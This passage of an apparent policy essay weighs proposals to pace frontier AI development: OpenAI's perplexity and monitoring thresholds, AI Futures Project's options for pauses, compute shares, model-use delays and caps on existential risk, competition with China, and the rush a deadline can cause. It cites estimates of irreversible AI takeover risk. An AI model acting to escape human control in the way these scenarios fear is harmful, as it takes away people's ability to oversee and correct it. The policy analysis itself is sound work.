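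Perplexity is precise, but it is a doubtful measure of danger. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The score also depends on which text the testers use and how the model divides it into pieces, so labs would need a common test. The monitoring requirement that OpenAI proposes for the first threshold seems to address the danger more directly.

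OpenAI has also decided to publish its progress on perplexity. This is a concession, since competitors could learn from it. But it would show them how far ahead OpenAI is and little about how careful it is. If the race model is correct, it would be better for them to know how careful OpenAI is than how far ahead it is.

The company also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same. Rivals have some reason to discount such statements. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace.

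### AI Futures' four options

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, responded to the staff letter with tentative proposals for domestic regulation. Its *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options, which the government could introduce roughly in order, starting with the simplest.

The simplest option is a temporary pause. The government could, for example, require labs to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers, which would leave none for training. The group thinks the government could impose this with little preparation and sees it as a stopgap.

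A longer-lasting rule would set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, with auditors checking the figures. That would leave 5% for making models more capable. Labs would have to publish the results of the safety research and most of its code. This is a clever answer to the problem of telling safety work from capability work, because a lab that used its safety share to make its models more capable would pay the whole cost but have to share the benefit with its competitors. The group admits that labs might keep their best methods out of the safety research to keep them secret, which could make the research less useful.

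Instead of these shares, labs could limit themselves to using models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. That wait is at least three times as long as Amodei's. The public would normally get a new model before its developer could use it to build the next one, so rivals would have less reason to fear what a lab was doing with a secret model. AI Futures Project adds that the rule would slow progress most if AI was rapidly improving itself, and would hold labs back little if it was not.

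The group's preferred option is a limit on risk. Several outside assessors with the same kind of access as employees would estimate how much existential risk each lab was creating, and the government would cap it at, say, 1% a month. This deals most directly with the belief that rivals are less careful, because it would stop careless labs and let careful ones continue. But nobody knows how to make these estimates reliably. Labs would press the assessors for low numbers, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. A limit on computing power is cruder but harder to abuse in that way.

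In the group's illustration, a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of leading to an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation reduces this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If each of three labs ran a 1% risk every month, their combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. A slower takeoff would need a stricter monthly limit, or the extra time would add risk instead of reducing it. The group contrasts its figure with the American aviation standard for a catastrophic failure, which is one in a billion per flight hour.

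### China and other labs outside the rules

An American law would not bind Chinese labs. Amodei thinks American labs have a lead of about six to twelve months at most. If each new generation of American AI had to wait 90 days while Chinese labs carried on, that lead would last for two to four generations.

That calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. AI Futures Project argues that it partly does, because Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of American ones and steal American methods. If American labs slowed down, there would be less to copy. Amodei would also keep export controls on chips and restrict China's remote access to data centres, which would help preserve the lead. But a Chinese lab could reasonably see those restrictions as an attempt to keep it behind for good, and hurry as a result.

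Cooperation would give the United States and China less reason to hurry. Amodei welcomed the White House's recent steps towards an incident hotline with China. A hotline might prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but neither country would learn from it what the other is training. To wait for long, each would need a way to verify that the other was waiting too.

Some American companies may be no more willing to slow down. While Anthropic delayed its next model, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A federal law would deal with this more easily than a voluntary agreement, since Google would have to obey it.

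### When the deadline causes the rush

A law requiring labs to slow down next year gives them a reason to speed up before it takes effect. Suppose Congress made the 90-day wait apply to any model that finished training after 1 July. A lab that expected to finish in August would have a strong reason to skip some tests and finish in June. If the rule instead covered every new model still within its first 90 days on 1 July, a model finished on 20 June could help with research for only ten days before it had to stop, so the lab would gain much less by rushing.

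AI Futures Project sees a related problem with its temporary pause, since labs might generate large amounts of training data in advance and use it later. A pause with little warning would give them less time to do this, but also less time to shut down experiments safely.

The danger is greater for a team that already has a decisive technology, because it might see the regulator as the rival about to stop it. A strict new law would then raise *h*. Whether the team rushed would depend on what it expected to happen after it was stopped. If it expected the worst, it could act on even a small risk of being stopped. In the earlier example, acting at once gave humanity a 76% chance of survival. If the team thinks the chance would be 80% after it was stopped, because the law would also stop its rivals and put the technology in competent hands, it should wait even if it is certain to be stopped.

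Unlike deterrence by sabotage, a law could give a lab some assurance about who will build AGI if it stops. The law could stop every lab at the same threshold and settle in advance who would take charge of a dangerous system. But Amodei's outline leaves the thresholds to an agency, and OpenAI calls its own plan a high-level idea, so in December 2026 a lab could not know what would happen to its technology or its rivals after it was told to stop.
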